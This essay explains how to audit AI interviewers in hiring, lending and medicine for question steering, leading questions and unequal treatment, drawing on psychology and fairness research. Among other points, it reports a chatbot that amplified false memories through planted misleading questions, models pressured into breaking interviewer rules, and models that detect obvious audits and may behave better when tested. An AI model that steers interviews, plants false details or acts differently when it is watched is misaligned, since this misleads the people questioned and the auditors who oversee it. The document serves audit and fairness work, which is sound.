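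An auditor can learn more by plotting how certain the system was at the end of each interview. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that when a prosecutor designs an investigation to maximise convictions, the judge is certain of innocence when acquitting but exactly at the threshold when convicting. If a system's refusals cluster just past the threshold while its acceptances come with far more certainty than they need, it may be stopping early in favour of refusal. A stopping rule that treats both verdicts alike, such as stopping once either leads by three answers, also produces clusters, but on both sides of the threshold.

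### True answers to an unfair selection of questions

The judge in that example knows how the prosecutor chose the evidence. A judge who doesn't know can go much further wrong.

Suppose a job applicant is strong on seven of ten topics and weak on the other three, and the system asks only about those three. The applicant answers truthfully and makes a poor impression on all of them. There are 120 ways to choose three topics from ten, so a random draw would pick these three once in 120 times on average.

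The judge has to decide whether the applicant is strong, with seven strong topics out of ten, or weak, with only three. Both are equally likely at the start. If the questions were a random sample, a strong applicant would give three weak answers 1 time in 120, and a weak applicant would do so 35 times in 120. The likelihood ratio is therefore 35 in favour of "weak", and a judge who treats the questions as a random sample becomes 97 percent certain that this applicant is weak, although the applicant is strong.

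But suppose the system had used the applicant's CV to find gaps to ask about. It would then have found three weak topics for either kind of applicant, so the three answers have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability should have stayed at 50 percent. The judge did not account for how the questions were chosen.

An auditor can detect this mistake with the same rule about averages. In the example, the judge's belief that the applicant is weak rises from 50 to 97 percent for everyone, when the average should have stayed at 50. The auditor can record a system's belief at the start and end of a few hundred ordinary interviews and compare the averages. If the changes in belief have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, 400 interviews give a margin of error of about 3 points. A gap larger than the margin of error means the system misreads the answers or its starting belief was wrong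 for these people. The test doesn't catch the prosecutor's kind of steering, which leaves the average unchanged.

### People who look for what they expect

Psychologists have studied how human questioners push towards a conclusion since the 1970s. In *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) asked half of a group of 58 students to find out whether a stranger was an extravert, and the other half to find out whether a stranger was an introvert. Each student chose 12 questions from a list of 26. Other students had classified 11 of the 26 as questions people would ask a known extravert, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?", 10 as questions for a known introvert, and 5 as neutral. Each group chose more of the questions that matched the trait it was checking for.

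In another experiment, some participants learned that 23 of the 30 women in the stranger's sorority were extraverts, and others that only 7 were. Both groups chose similar questions, even though they understood how this affected the likelihood that the stranger was an extravert. Offering a $25 prize for the most informative set of questions didn't help either. Only two of the 30 competitors chose equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions.

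The questions also affected how respondents came across. Twelve listeners heard only the respondents' answers from 40 real interviews and didn't know what the interviewers were checking. They rated respondents as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic when the interviewer was checking whether the person was an extravert. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on question choice, because only four of the ten ratings differed clearly and the combined score was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

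The list exaggerated the bias. With only 5 neutral questions available, anyone choosing 12 had to include at least 7 that presumed a trait. Many of these also couldn't test the hypothesis, since an introvert can explain how to liven up a party as well as an extravert can. When later experimenters offered a mix of questions that separate the two types well and questions that don't, people mostly preferred the informative ones. The original result is therefore better evidence of what happens when most of the available questions are loaded than of a universal urge to confirm. This is useful to designers because they control which questions are available.

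### Interrogators who expect guilt

*I think you did it!* cites an examination of 1,067 police interviews with suspects in the United Kingdom, which found that the interviewer was already certain of the suspect's guilt in 73 percent of cases.

Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003), in *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*, tested how expecting guilt affects an interrogation. They paired 52 student interrogators with 52 suspects, some guilty of a mock theft and others innocent. They led half of the interrogators to believe that most suspects were guilty and the other half that most were innocent. Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, judged more suspects guilty and pressed harder for a confession. The pressure was greatest on innocent suspects. Neutral observers who listened to recordings perceived the suspects whose interrogators expected guilt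 as more defensive and "somewhat more guilty".

*Role of Confirmation Bias in Suspect Interviews* (Hill, Memon and McGeorge, 2008) also found, over three studies, that expecting guilt changed how people questioned and led to a self-fulfilling prophecy. In one later role-played interview, however, participants given information suggesting guilt ended up with much the same view of an innocent suspect as those given information suggesting innocence. This was a weak test, because the information had barely made the two groups' expectations differ.

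Most of these experiments used students, but *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations* (Lidén, Gräns and Juslin, 2018) tested 60 Swedish police officers, each with 12 ambiguous case summaries. In four cases, the officer decided whether to apprehend the suspect. In the others, the officer learned what a colleague or a prosecutor had decided. The officers then wrote six questions for the suspect and chose another six from a list. Raters scored the written questions from 1 (presuming innocence) to 7 (presuming guilt), with 4 as neutral. The average was 5.23 for suspects who were apprehended and 4.42 for those who were not.

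Having someone else decide whether to apprehend a suspect helped only a little. The gap between apprehended and other suspects was 1.08 points when the officers had decided themselves, 0.70 when a colleague had and 0.65 when a prosecutor had. Part of the 1.08-point gap may be due to officers apprehending the suspects with stronger evidence against them, although the researchers found no sign of this. About half of the officers guessed that the study was about objectivity or bias, but this didn't noticeably change their questions. Telling a person to "be objective" may therefore do little, and a developer who gives a model this instruction should measure whether it works.

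In 1978 Snyder and Swann knew of no procedure that stopped people from searching for confirmation. Two approaches have since shown promise. The first is a list that pairs each guilt-presuming question with a neutral one. When the Swedish officers chose from this list, they picked about two guilt-presuming questions out of six, whether or not the suspect had been apprehended. The list isn't a complete solution, since Kassin and colleagues' interrogators also chose from prepared questions and still favoured the ones that presumed guilt. The second approach is skill in asking open questions. In *Skill in interviewing reduces confirmation bias* (2012), interviewers questioned children about a staged event, and half of the interviewers first received a mixture of true and false information about it. Only those who had been poor at keeping to open questions in an earlier interview showed the bias.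 The researchers measured this skill rather than teaching it, so the good interviewers may have differed in other ways too.

This is a reason for an AI interviewer to use tested wording on any topic that can decide the verdict, and to start each topic with an open question.

### Questions that supply the answer

Leading questions work partly because respondents cooperate. *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982) reanalysed the 40 interviews from 1978 and found that respondents accepted the premise of the question 97 percent of the time, whether or not it fitted their personality. Most people have been both outgoing and shy at some point, so they can give a true example of either.

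A question can also reveal facts that later look like evidence when the person repeats them. In a mock crime experiment with 59 students, Alceste, Jones and Kassin (2020) found that investigators disclosed details of the crime to innocent as well as guilty suspects, and that false confessions then included those details accurately. An AI interviewer could do the same by asking an applicant, "Did you leave in March because of the missing stock?" If the applicant then mentions the missing stock, a judge might treat it as an admission. To check for this, a program can find where each detail that counted towards the verdict first appeared in the transcript. A detail that first appeared in a question deserves much less weight.

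Chatbots can also change what people remember. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, showed 200 people a video of a crime. Some participants then answered questions, five of them misleading, from a survey, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot built on a language model. The language-model chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled users in 36.4 percent of their responses. A week later, its users had about as many false memories as before and were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own.

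The researchers planted the misleading questions, so the experiment measures how much harm a suggestive chatbot can do, not how often ordinary chatbots ask such questions. The comparison with the survey is the most useful part for a designer because a conversation, unlike a form, can reinforce a false detail after the respondent has accepted it. An interviewer that replies "Thanks, that confirms it" is therefore riskier than one that moves on without comment.

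A second interview can correct only some of the effects of leading questions. Swann and colleagues describe an experiment in which leading questions changed how people described themselves, but only for a few days. But if a chatbot has altered a person's memory for a week or longer, a human reviewer who asks that person again may get the same false answer. Documents from before the first interview are a better check.

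### Measuring which way the questions lean

*MTDiag* proposes an automatic way to measure topic choice in medical interviews. It covers 1.3 million synthetic patients, 68,346 emergency department patients and 415 cases from published reports. A program matches the medical terms in each question to standard codes, then uses a database of each disease's symptoms to work out which diagnoses the question relates to. In the three-week headache case, the examiner who missed the inflamed arteries asked about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, none of which relates to the correct diagnosis.

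The proposed measure flags anchoring when every symptom the examiner asks about belongs to a single wrong diagnosis. This is strict, since one question about another disease is enough to avoid the flag. The measure also requires knowing the true diagnosis, which an auditor has for test cases but not for a live interview. A lender may have to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused borrower would have repaid. *MTDiag* reports no results for any model, so it is still unknown how well the measure works.

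Matching questions to topics can also mislead. Suppose the leading diagnosis has a probability of 80 percent, and the system asks about a symptom found in 98 percent of patients with that disease and 50 percent of other patients. The question seems designed to confirm the diagnosis, but a "no" would lower its probability to 14 percent. If the system instead asks about a symptom found in 50 percent of patients with the disease and 40 percent of the others, a "yes" raises the probability to 83 percent and a "no" lowers it only to 77 percent, so neither answer can change the leading diagnosis.

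A better measure is the share of questions that could have refuted the leading hypothesis. For each turn, the auditor identifies the hypothesis that was most probable at that point and works out whether any realistic answer would have lowered its probability below a set level, such as 50 percent. This calculation needs the probability of each answer under each hypothesis, which MoBayes stores in a table. For systems that don't store these probabilities, another model or a panel of experts has to estimate them, and the result depends on those estimates.

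The share of questions that could refute the leading hypothesis falls as an interview goes on, because no single answer can overturn a hypothesis that many earlier answers support. The auditor should therefore compare this share with how often the pool contained such a question over the same turns. If only two of a system's first eight questions could have refuted its leading hypothesis, but the pool contained such questions at seven of those eight turns, the system was avoiding them. A system can also score well by asking for facts it already has, so the auditor should exclude questions whose answers were in the file.

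Two experiments don't require probabilities. One reverses the task, as Snyder and Swann did. The auditor tells the system to find out whether a borrower is likely to repay, and in a second run whether the same borrower is likely to default. These are logically the same task, so the questions and verdicts should differ no more than they do between two runs with identical instructions. If they differ more, the system is looking for evidence of whichever outcome its instructions mention.

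In the other experiment, the system conducts its interview as usual and then asks three more questions drawn at random from its list of topics. The applicant who is strong on seven of the ten topics would give an average of 2.1 strong answers to the random questions, compared with none to the three that the system chose. One interview proves little, but a consistent difference over several hundred shows that the system's questions make applicants look worse than a fair sample would. The interviews take slightly longer, but the random questions can also bring out facts that the system would have missed.

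### Rating the wording blind

It is easier to have people judge a question's wording than to score it with a formula. In the Swedish experiment, four law students and one of the researchers rated each question without knowing whether the suspect had been apprehended or who had made that decision. They counted "Can you please tell me what happened before the police arrived?" as neutral and "Why did you point a gun at the plaintiff?" as presuming guilt, because the suspect denied pointing a gun. The raters had the case summary because they needed to know which facts were in dispute.

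The raters' agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so one person's rating of one question isn't reliable. An auditor needs several raters and should compare averages over many questions. Language models can do some of the rating if the auditor first checks their ratings against people's ratings of the same questions.

Raters should see the questions without the answers. In Swann and colleagues' first experiment, 155 students judged the personality of people in recorded interviews. Listeners who heard only the questions rated the questions as clearly biased, at 5.24 on a 7-point scale. Those who also heard the answers rated them at 4.38, no higher than people who had heard no interview did. The answers apparently drew their attention away from the questions.

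Even a perfect rating of wording would miss the other three ways that questions can push towards a conclusion. "Tell me about your experience with spreadsheets" is a neutral question, but it still counts against an applicant if the system asks only about three topics where the applicant is weak, and spreadsheets are one of them. An auditor can use the same blind method to test follow-up questions. Raters mark each answer as favourable, unfavourable or neither, and a program counts how many follow-up questions each kind of answer received.

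### Systems that must look for contrary evidence

A designer can add a component that challenges the leading hypothesis, instead of only checking for steering afterwards. Marozzo and Liò describe a medical example, MAI-DxO, in which a role called Dr. Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong. Their own system for technical faults has a similar component, which works through the answers, identifies an observation that would weaken the leading explanation, and suggests a question about it. Agreement between the system's two lines of reasoning isn't enough to end the interview if a specific rival explanation remains unchallenged.

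The researchers tested the system on 100 solved problems from technical forums, scoring each diagnosis from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched the reported cause. The full system scored 79.2, compared with 74.0 without the challenger and 72.8 for a simpler system that also reasoned and asked questions. Removing the challenger therefore eliminated most of the full system's lead over the simpler one. The full system also asked more questions than the simpler one (5.2 against 3.7 on average), which may account for part of its lead. The margin of error for the full system runs from 72.7 to 83.7, and the researchers give none for the version without the challenger.

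In a separate test with ten cases, a plausible but wrong explanation was added to the user's description. The average score fell from 80 to 76, and the system adopted the wrong explanation in two cases. Ten cases are too few for a firm estimate, but they show that a system with a challenger can still adopt a wrong explanation suggested to it.

A challenger also can't ensure that the judge uses what it finds. If the system had always selected the best explanation on its own list, it would have scored 89.2, ten points more than it did. When the challenger and the interviewer use the same language model, they may overlook the same possibilities. An auditor can test for this by planting a decisive fact in the respondent's record and counting how often the challenger asks about it.

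### What a separate judge can and can't correct

Another common safeguard is to have one system ask the questions and another give the verdict. The second system hasn't made an earlier guess that could bias its verdict. Separating the two roles also makes the source of an error easier to find, as when Kesmen and colleagues gave the same answers to different judges. But the judge still receives evidence that the questioner selected.

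The experiments with human observers suggest that this is a serious limit. In Kassin and colleagues' study, the interrogators' expectations affected the judgements of listeners who had no expectations of their own. In Swann and colleagues' study, the same respondents answered both extravert and introvert questions. Listeners who heard the questions and answers rated them 5.25 for extraversion on a 7-point scale after the extravert questions, and 3.66 after the introvert questions.

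Warning listeners about the questions was not enough either. In a second experiment with 198 students, Swann and colleagues told some listeners that the interviewer had drawn the questions at random from a fishbowl. Of those told this, listeners who heard only the questions stopped drawing conclusions from them, but listeners who also heard the answers still rated the respondent about one point more extraverted after the extravert questions. A language model may handle such a warning better or worse than people do, so a developer who relies on a warning should run the same comparison.

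*Whose Bias?* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2021) uses an economic model to compare investigators who are overconfident that a defendant is guilty with judges who are equally overconfident. In this model, an innocent defendant always does best with an unbiased judge. But if either the investigator or the judge must be biased, the defendant may prefer it to be the judge. In some circumstances, an innocent defendant is better off with a slightly biased investigator than with an unbiased one, so removing bias from the questioner doesn't help everyone.

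A separate judge works better when it can see what the system didn't ask about. The designer can give it the list of topics the system could have asked about, a description of how the system chose among them, and anything else that influenced the choice, such as the CV. The judge should also be able to send the case back with its own questions. In the ten-topic example, a judge that sees seven topics remain open can ask about two or three of them before deciding.

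### When a one-sided interview is sound

A system may ask mostly about one topic because the person's answers call for it, so a skewed sequence of questions doesn't prove steering. A patient who reports crushing chest pain should get mostly questions about the heart. If a borrower says that a court has ordered repayment of an old debt, a careful loan officer will ask several questions about it. Spreading the questions evenly across topics would make both interviews worse. Comparing the system's choices with a random draw is therefore useful for the ten-topic applicant, who had given no answers when the system chose its first topic, but not for questions that follow up on earlier answers.

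An auditor can check whether a person's answers justify a run of questions about, say, debt by stopping the interview just before that run begins. The auditor then gives the transcript so far to several experienced interviewers or to a reference system, such as a program that maximises expected information gain. If they would also ask about debt, the earlier answers justify the questions. If most of them would ask about income instead, the system's choice needs another justification. This comparison is unreliable if the interviewers or reference system choose questions poorly or share the audited system's assumptions.

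The auditor can also change only the borrower's answer. Suppose the borrower says the debt was a clerical error and has a letter to prove it. A system that responds to the evidence should ask to see the letter and then move on to other topics. If it goes on to ask four more questions about debts, and does the same for most borrowers with such a letter, it is not responding to their answers.

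## Comparing how different people are questioned

A lender's system might accept one borrower's letter about a clerical error, yet ask another who sent the same letter four more questions about debt. If the second borrower has a foreign-sounding name, the difference may be discrimination. But adaptive systems ask people different questions by design, so an auditor first has to decide what should be equal.

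### Four kinds of equal treatment

A designer could ask everyone the same questions, measure everyone with the same precision, keep error rates the same in every group, or put the same burden on everyone. An invented exam shows how far these aims can diverge. Competent native speakers are 1 unit above the pass mark. Sixteen well-matched questions measure their ability with a standard error of 0.5, so 2.3 percent of them fail because of measurement error. Competent second-language speakers are only 0.5 units above the pass mark. Complicated wording hides some of what they know, so each question discriminates half as sharply among them and provides a quarter of the information. They also need twice as long to answer each question.

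If native speakers always get 16 questions, the results for second-language speakers are roughly as follows:

| What is the same for both groups | Questions for second-language speakers | Standard error | Competent candidates who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 8 | 1.41 | 36% |
| Questions | 16 | 1.0 | 31% |
| Precision | 64 | 0.5 | 16% |
| Error rate | 256 | 0.25 | 2.3% |

For failure rates to be equal, the exam would have to question second-language speakers for 32 times as long as native speakers. Rewriting the questions to be equally informative for both groups would reduce the number second-language speakers must answer from 256 to 64. The rest of the difference would remain because these candidates are closer to the pass mark.

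Exam researchers ran into such conflicts long ago. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) describes how work between 1966 and 1976 produced many of the fairness criteria now common in machine learning. One criterion required a given score to predict the same later performance in every group. Another required the number of people selected from each group to be in proportion to the number who would succeed. In 1971 Richard Darlington proved that a test can meet both only if it predicts success perfectly or if success is unrelated to group membership. Nancy Cole, who proposed another criterion in 1973, wrote in 2001 that researchers had still not agreed on how to determine whether a test is fair. Before seeing any results, a buyer should therefore decide which kind of equality matters most and how much of the others to give up for it.

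### Questions that are harder for one group

Complicated wording can also make a question harder for some people than for others with the same ability. When such a difference exists between groups, it is called differential item functioning (DIF), and it can occur in questionnaires too. *Dimensionality and scale properties of the Edinburgh Depression Scale (EDS)* found that men were less likely to report crying than women with the same level of depression. Over the whole questionnaire, biases in the opposite direction cancelled this one out. An adaptive version might ask a man about crying but skip the questions that would have offset the bias.

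DIF can also distort results more in an adaptive exam. The exam is shorter, so each question has more influence on the result, as *The Effect of ratio of items indicating differential item functioning* (2022) points out. Suppose a Rasch question is one unit harder for second-language speakers than the exam's figures indicate. If all questions are equally informative, the question lowers their ability estimates by about one unit divided by the number of questions, which is 0.017 in a fixed exam of 60 questions and 0.033 in an adaptive exam of 30. In the adaptive exam, a wrong answer also changes which questions come next.

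An adaptive exam can sometimes correct for this. Piromsombat (2014), in *Differential item functioning in computerized adaptive testing*, simulated 30-question exams in which 6, 15 or 24 questions were unfair to one group. When the unfair questions came early and were moderate in number and bias, later questions brought the estimates back to the right level. With more unfair questions or larger biases, the estimates didn't fully recover.

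A biased question may also be harmless because the system never asks it. *Psychometric properties and reference values of nine PROMIS parent-proxy measures* examined Dutch questionnaires that parents answer about young children. One question about depressive symptoms worked differently for people with different levels of education, but a simulated adaptive version never selected it. An auditor should therefore consider how often the system asks each biased question and who receives it.

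DIF is harder to find in an adaptive exam because the usual checks compare people with the same total score, which doesn't work when examinees get different questions. *Dependencies in Item-Adaptive CAT Data and Differential Item Functioning Detection* (Kaptur, Kern and colleagues, 2024) argues that comparing people with the same final ability estimate isn't enough either, because their estimates may have been very different when the system selected the question. The paper's model groups examinees by their estimate just before the question, then tests whether belonging to a particular population still predicts the answer. In simulations it performed better than the alternatives, particularly on longer exams and for frequently used questions. All these methods work poorly if many of the exam's questions are unfair, because the ability estimates are then biased too.

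An AI interviewer that writes its own questions rarely asks two people exactly the same one, so an auditor can't run an ordinary DIF test. The auditor can instead test more roughly, by grouping questions by topic and comparing how well equally qualified people from different groups do on each topic. In 2019, Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no machine-learning counterpart to DIF. They suggested comparing the inputs of people from different groups who have the same predicted result, such as the incomes of borrowers with the same estimated chance of repaying.

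### Questions that take longer

A question can be equally difficult for everyone and still disadvantage some examinees. In *Effects of Differentially Time-Consuming Tests on Computer-Adaptive Test Scores*, Bridgeman and Cline (2004) examined results from more than 100,000 people who took the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate study. The adaptive version had a fixed number of questions and strict time limits. On the analytical section, about half of the examinees would have had to guess the last six answers to finish in time. Stronger examinees had to guess even more because their questions generally took longer.

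The scoring model accounted for how difficult each examinee's questions were but not for how long they took to answer. Examinees who got unusually many slow questions appeared to score lower than others of comparable ability. Bridgeman and Cline caution that this effect is hard to establish, because slow questions tend to be difficult and the section measured more than one ability. A straightforward remedy is to record how long each question usually takes and limit the total expected time for each examinee's questions.

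Slow questions can be an even bigger problem for someone who uses a screen reader or is still learning the language. Many exams give such candidates a fixed percentage of extra time. That allowance may be enough for one set of questions and too little for another, so an exam board should measure the time these candidates need on the questions they actually get.

### Asking more to treat people more fairly

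Adaptive questioning can also reduce unfairness, because a system can collect more information about people it would otherwise misjudge. In *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) tested this as an alternative to randomization, which equalizes error rates by replacing some verdicts with random ones for the group the system judges more accurately. Randomization makes decisions worse for that group without improving them for the other.

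Instead, the researchers varied how many facts the system collected. In one version, it collected a fixed number of facts about each person in a group. In the other, it kept collecting facts about a person until the predicted probability passed an upper or lower limit, no facts remained, or further facts stopped helping. The system made its predictions with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. When a fact was missing, the system followed both of the tree branches that depended on it and averaged the results.

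| Data | Prediction | Records | Facts available | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican household survey | Poverty | 70,305 | 183 | Urban and rural, younger and older families |
| Adult income | Income above $50,000 | 49,000 | 14 | White and non-white |
| German credit | Creditworthiness | 1,000 | 24 | Younger and older |
| Heart health | Heart condition | 906 | 17 | Younger and older |

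Rural households in the Mexican data were harder to classify than urban ones. The researchers could give both groups the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate by collecting different amounts of information. This worked in three of the four datasets, but in the income data no setting produced the same pair of error rates for white and non-white people. The researchers either set a number of facts to collect for each group or decided the number person by person. For the same average number of facts, both methods usually made fewer errors than randomising verdicts did. Deciding person by person generally worked better, and setting a number for each group may also be unlawful.

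Randomising is a weak baseline because it makes decisions worse by design. The comparison does not show whether both groups would do better than they would under a system that used the same number of facts solely to maximise accuracy. The facts also came from completed records, whereas real people may misunderstand a question, refuse to answer or leave.

*Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2020) considers whom a lender should investigate further when each check uses money it could have lent. In the paper's example, the lender has $2,000 and 13 applicants. A loan costs $400, and an extra check, for instance of how regularly someone pays phone bills, costs $50. Five applicants have credit histories, and a loan to any of them produces an expected benefit of $750. The other eight have no formal history. A loan would produce a benefit of $1,000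 for each of four of them and nothing for the other four, but the lender can't tell them apart without a check.

Without checks, the lender lends to the five people with credit histories, for a total benefit of $3,750. If it spends $400 on checking the other eight, it can expect to find and lend to four good applicants, for a benefit of $4,000. Checking the first five would waste money because it would reveal nothing new. The general rule is to investigate people when the result could plausibly change the decision, which usually means people near the threshold.

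### The cost to the people questioned

In the example, the five applicants with credit histories now get no loans, and four of the other eight hand over their phone bills but are still refused. Cai and colleagues note that Americans who need small loans but can't get them are disproportionately Black and Hispanic. A rule that investigates people without credit histories may therefore intrude more often on Black and Hispanic applicants, even if it never uses race. Noriega-Campero and colleagues acknowledge that questions can cause people to lose money, opportunities and privacy, but leave those losses to future work.

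Cai and colleagues also doubt that equal error rates are the right goal, citing earlier work in which equalising them harmed the groups that designers wanted to protect. This could happen in their example if the four unsuitable applicants would default and the lender wanted to accept every good borrower in both groups. If it had enough money but couldn't do any checks, it would have to lend to all eight people without credit histories, leaving four of them with debts they couldn't repay. Cai and colleagues would instead maximise the total benefit while guaranteeing each group a minimum share.

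Active fairness avoids some of this harm because the lender can find the good borrowers by asking more questions. But extra questions may not help with a group that is hard to classify. The only way to equalise the error rates would then be to ask the other group too few questions, which helps nobody. An auditor should therefore check whether the error rates became equal because one group's fell or because the other's rose.

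Later work tries to help people who undersell themselves without giving any group a longer interview. In *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation*, Du, Dwork and colleagues (2026) cite evidence of this underselling, such as LinkedIn's report that American women list 11 percent fewer skills than men with similar jobs and experience. No later correction can recover a skill that an applicant never mentioned, so their system asks applicants questions. It chooses them from a pool that people wrote in advance and anyone can audit, and every applicant answers the same number.

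The system also corrects its scores so that its errors are nearly unrelated to how people present themselves. For every style trait *c*, such as how extraverted a person sounds, it requires

$$\left|\,\text{average of } c \times (\text{predicted skill}-\text{true skill})\,\right|\le\varepsilon$$

If the system consistently underrated applicants who sounded modest, the average for modesty would be well below zero and the system would fail the test. In a trial on leadership skill, where the limit was 0.01, the largest such average fell from 0.048 to 0.002 after the correction, and accuracy rose from 93.7 to 100 percent.

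These results are much too good to expect from real interviews. A language model trained on professional profiles simulated the applicants. Each "question" added a skill to a profile and had the model rewrite the person's summary. The trial shows that such a correction is possible, but not that modest people will reveal their skills after two questions in a real interview.

### What audits of verdicts can see

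Most audits of hiring models give the model a finished file, change one detail and compare the verdicts. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models this way. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. The model answered only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone screening. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no clear difference. A sample this large can reveal gaps that a few hundred interviews would miss.

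An audit's result can depend on what testers ask the model to decide. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV but recommended lower pay for her. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple tests. Being listed first helped an applicant as much as any demographic difference did. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) likewise found little or no bias from names across 210 CVs, but the order of two CVs affected which one the model chose.

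Names are only one kind of cue. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026) proposes adding signs of disability, language, age, sex and place of residence to otherwise identical CVs, then checking how the ranking changes. Speech and writing style can matter too. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, gave seven models interview answers in two versions, one confident and one with phrases such as "I think" and "it seems". Each interview used ten questions from a set of 100, and the researchers repeated it 20 times per version for each model. The confident answers averaged 3.28 out of 5 and the hedged ones 2.61, about 20 percent lower, although the content was meant to be the same. (The published figure of 25.6 percent roughly matches the gap as a share of the lower score.)

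The researchers present this as a possible source of bias against women, but a study they cite found that women hedge only slightly more often than men in job interviews (22.1 versus 20.3 times per 1,000 words). The effect on the average woman would therefore be much smaller than the gap between the two versions. It could still be large for someone who hedges a lot, including a person speaking cautiously in a second language.

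In their final reasoning, models noted missing detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. A model judging a fixed file can't ask for more detail, so noting the gap can only affect the score. An AI interviewer might ask the hedging applicant for more detail, which could help, or spend so long on one answer that it never reaches the applicant's strongest topic. Zhao and Wei warn that a fluent interviewer may still ask irrelevant questions or reward a communication style unrelated to the job.

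An AI interviewer can treat people unequally and still pass an audit of its verdicts. Suppose it asks one applicant about a gap in employment and an equally qualified applicant about their achievements. Even an unbiased judge may then prefer the second applicant. An audit that gives the judge identical files would miss this because it doesn't test which questions each applicant is asked.

### An audit of the questions themselves

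No published audit appears to have compared the questions an AI interviewer asks otherwise identical people from different groups. The closest study is *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models follow the rules of an assigned role when users pressure them. One of its five roles is a job interviewer, whose rules forbid asking materially different questions because of a candidate's background. The study ran 240 simulated conversations in this role with each of three models.

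Qwen3-32B clearly broke the rule requiring a structured assessment in 81.1 percent of its conversations, for example by giving candidates answers it should have withheld. The researchers designed the conversations to provoke breaches, so ordinary applicants would see far fewer. Across the interviewer tests, breaches were most common when the candidate redirected the conversation. An interviewer like this may favor people confident enough to steer the interview. But the researchers didn't vary candidates' demographic groups, so their results can't show whether the questions differed by group.

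An auditor can fill this gap with a paired test. The auditor writes, say, 200 candidate records with fixed answers and makes two versions of each that differ in only one cue, such as the name. As in the order test, the system interviews each version twice, so the auditor can separate the effect of the cue from chance.

| What to compare | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Topic | How often each topic comes up, and how early |
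| Difficulty | Measured difficulty, or how many people in a reference group answer well |
| Tone | Ratings by people who see only the questions, with the cue removed |
| Number | Questions, follow-ups on each topic and minutes spent |

Suppose two interviews with the same version share 80 percent of their topics on average. The cue has little effect on the choice of topics if interviews with different versions also share about 80 percent, and a large effect if they share only 65 percent. The auditor should also check how the questions differ, such as whether one version gets more questions about weaknesses. If the number of follow-ups has a standard deviation of 2 across repeats, this test would estimate the average difference between versions to within about 0.3 follow-ups.

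The auditor should search separately for rare questions, because a single question about pregnancy or an applicant's country of birth can matter more than a small difference in averages. If the search finds none in 400 interviews, the true rate is probably below 0.75 percent, but it may not be zero. With many topics and cues, some differences will look significant by chance, so the auditor should choose the main comparisons beforehand and repeat the test on new candidates if it shows any unexpected difference.

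Once two interviews diverge, the answers also differ and may justify different follow-up questions. The auditor can separate the effect of the cue from that of the answers by stopping an interview partway, changing only the cue in the transcript, and generating the next question 20 times for each version. If the system asks about debt 14 times for one borrower and 5 times for the other, the answers can't explain the difference because they are identical. The auditor should repeat this test at several points in many interviews.

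The test should also look as much like a normal interview as possible, because a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always detected an obvious audit. The cue should appear where it would in a real application, and the candidates should differ from one pair to the next.

### Choosing the cue

The two versions of a loan application should have the same income, debts and payment history, but different names or neighbourhoods. For each version, the auditor can count the system's questions about missed payments and savings, and the documents it requests. Asking one applicant for a payslip and the other for six months of bank statements is unequal questioning, even if both get the loan.

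To test the effect of accent, an auditor needs recordings of several speakers with different accents reading the same answers aloud. The auditor should check the system's transcripts first, because a misheard answer may lead to a request to repeat it, a needless follow-up or a wrong entry in the record. If the difference in questioning disappears when the system is given an accurate transcript, the speech recognition caused it. Dialect can also matter in writing. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone.

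To test how the system treats second-language speakers, the auditor can rewrite the answers in simpler grammar with typical mistakes. Several people should confirm that both versions contain the same facts, since a missing detail may justify a follow-up question. The system should ask for clarification when the meaning is unclear, but it should not treat grammar mistakes as a sign that the applicant lacks a skill, unless the job requires correct grammar.

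Disability is more difficult because equal treatment may require different questions. An interviewer should ask whether a deaf applicant needs captions, but has no reason to ask that applicant more questions about working under pressure than other applicants get. Before the test, the auditor should agree with disabled people and a lawyer on which extra questions are acceptable. A voice system may also cut off an applicant who stammers if it interprets a long pause as the end of an answer.

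When the questions differ, the auditor still needs to find out whether this affects verdicts. The auditor removes the cue from both transcripts and gives each one to the same judge several times. If verdicts differ more between the two transcripts than between repeats of the same one, the questioning has produced unequal evidence. Even if they don't, some applicants may have gone through a longer or more intrusive interview for the same result.

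## Recording an interview so that others can check it

Many of these tests need more than a transcript, which contains only what the two sides said to each other. To stop a lender's interview partway and see what the system would ask next, an auditor also has to know what information the system had at that point and how it was choosing its questions.

### What to record

Suppose a transcript shows that a borrower mentioned a signed contract and the system then approved the loan. A reader can't tell what else the system might have asked, how much that answer affected the decision, which records the system had opened or why it stopped asking questions. The developer has to save these details during the interview because most of them can't be recovered later.

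A log entry for the last question of that interview might look like this. The figures are invented.

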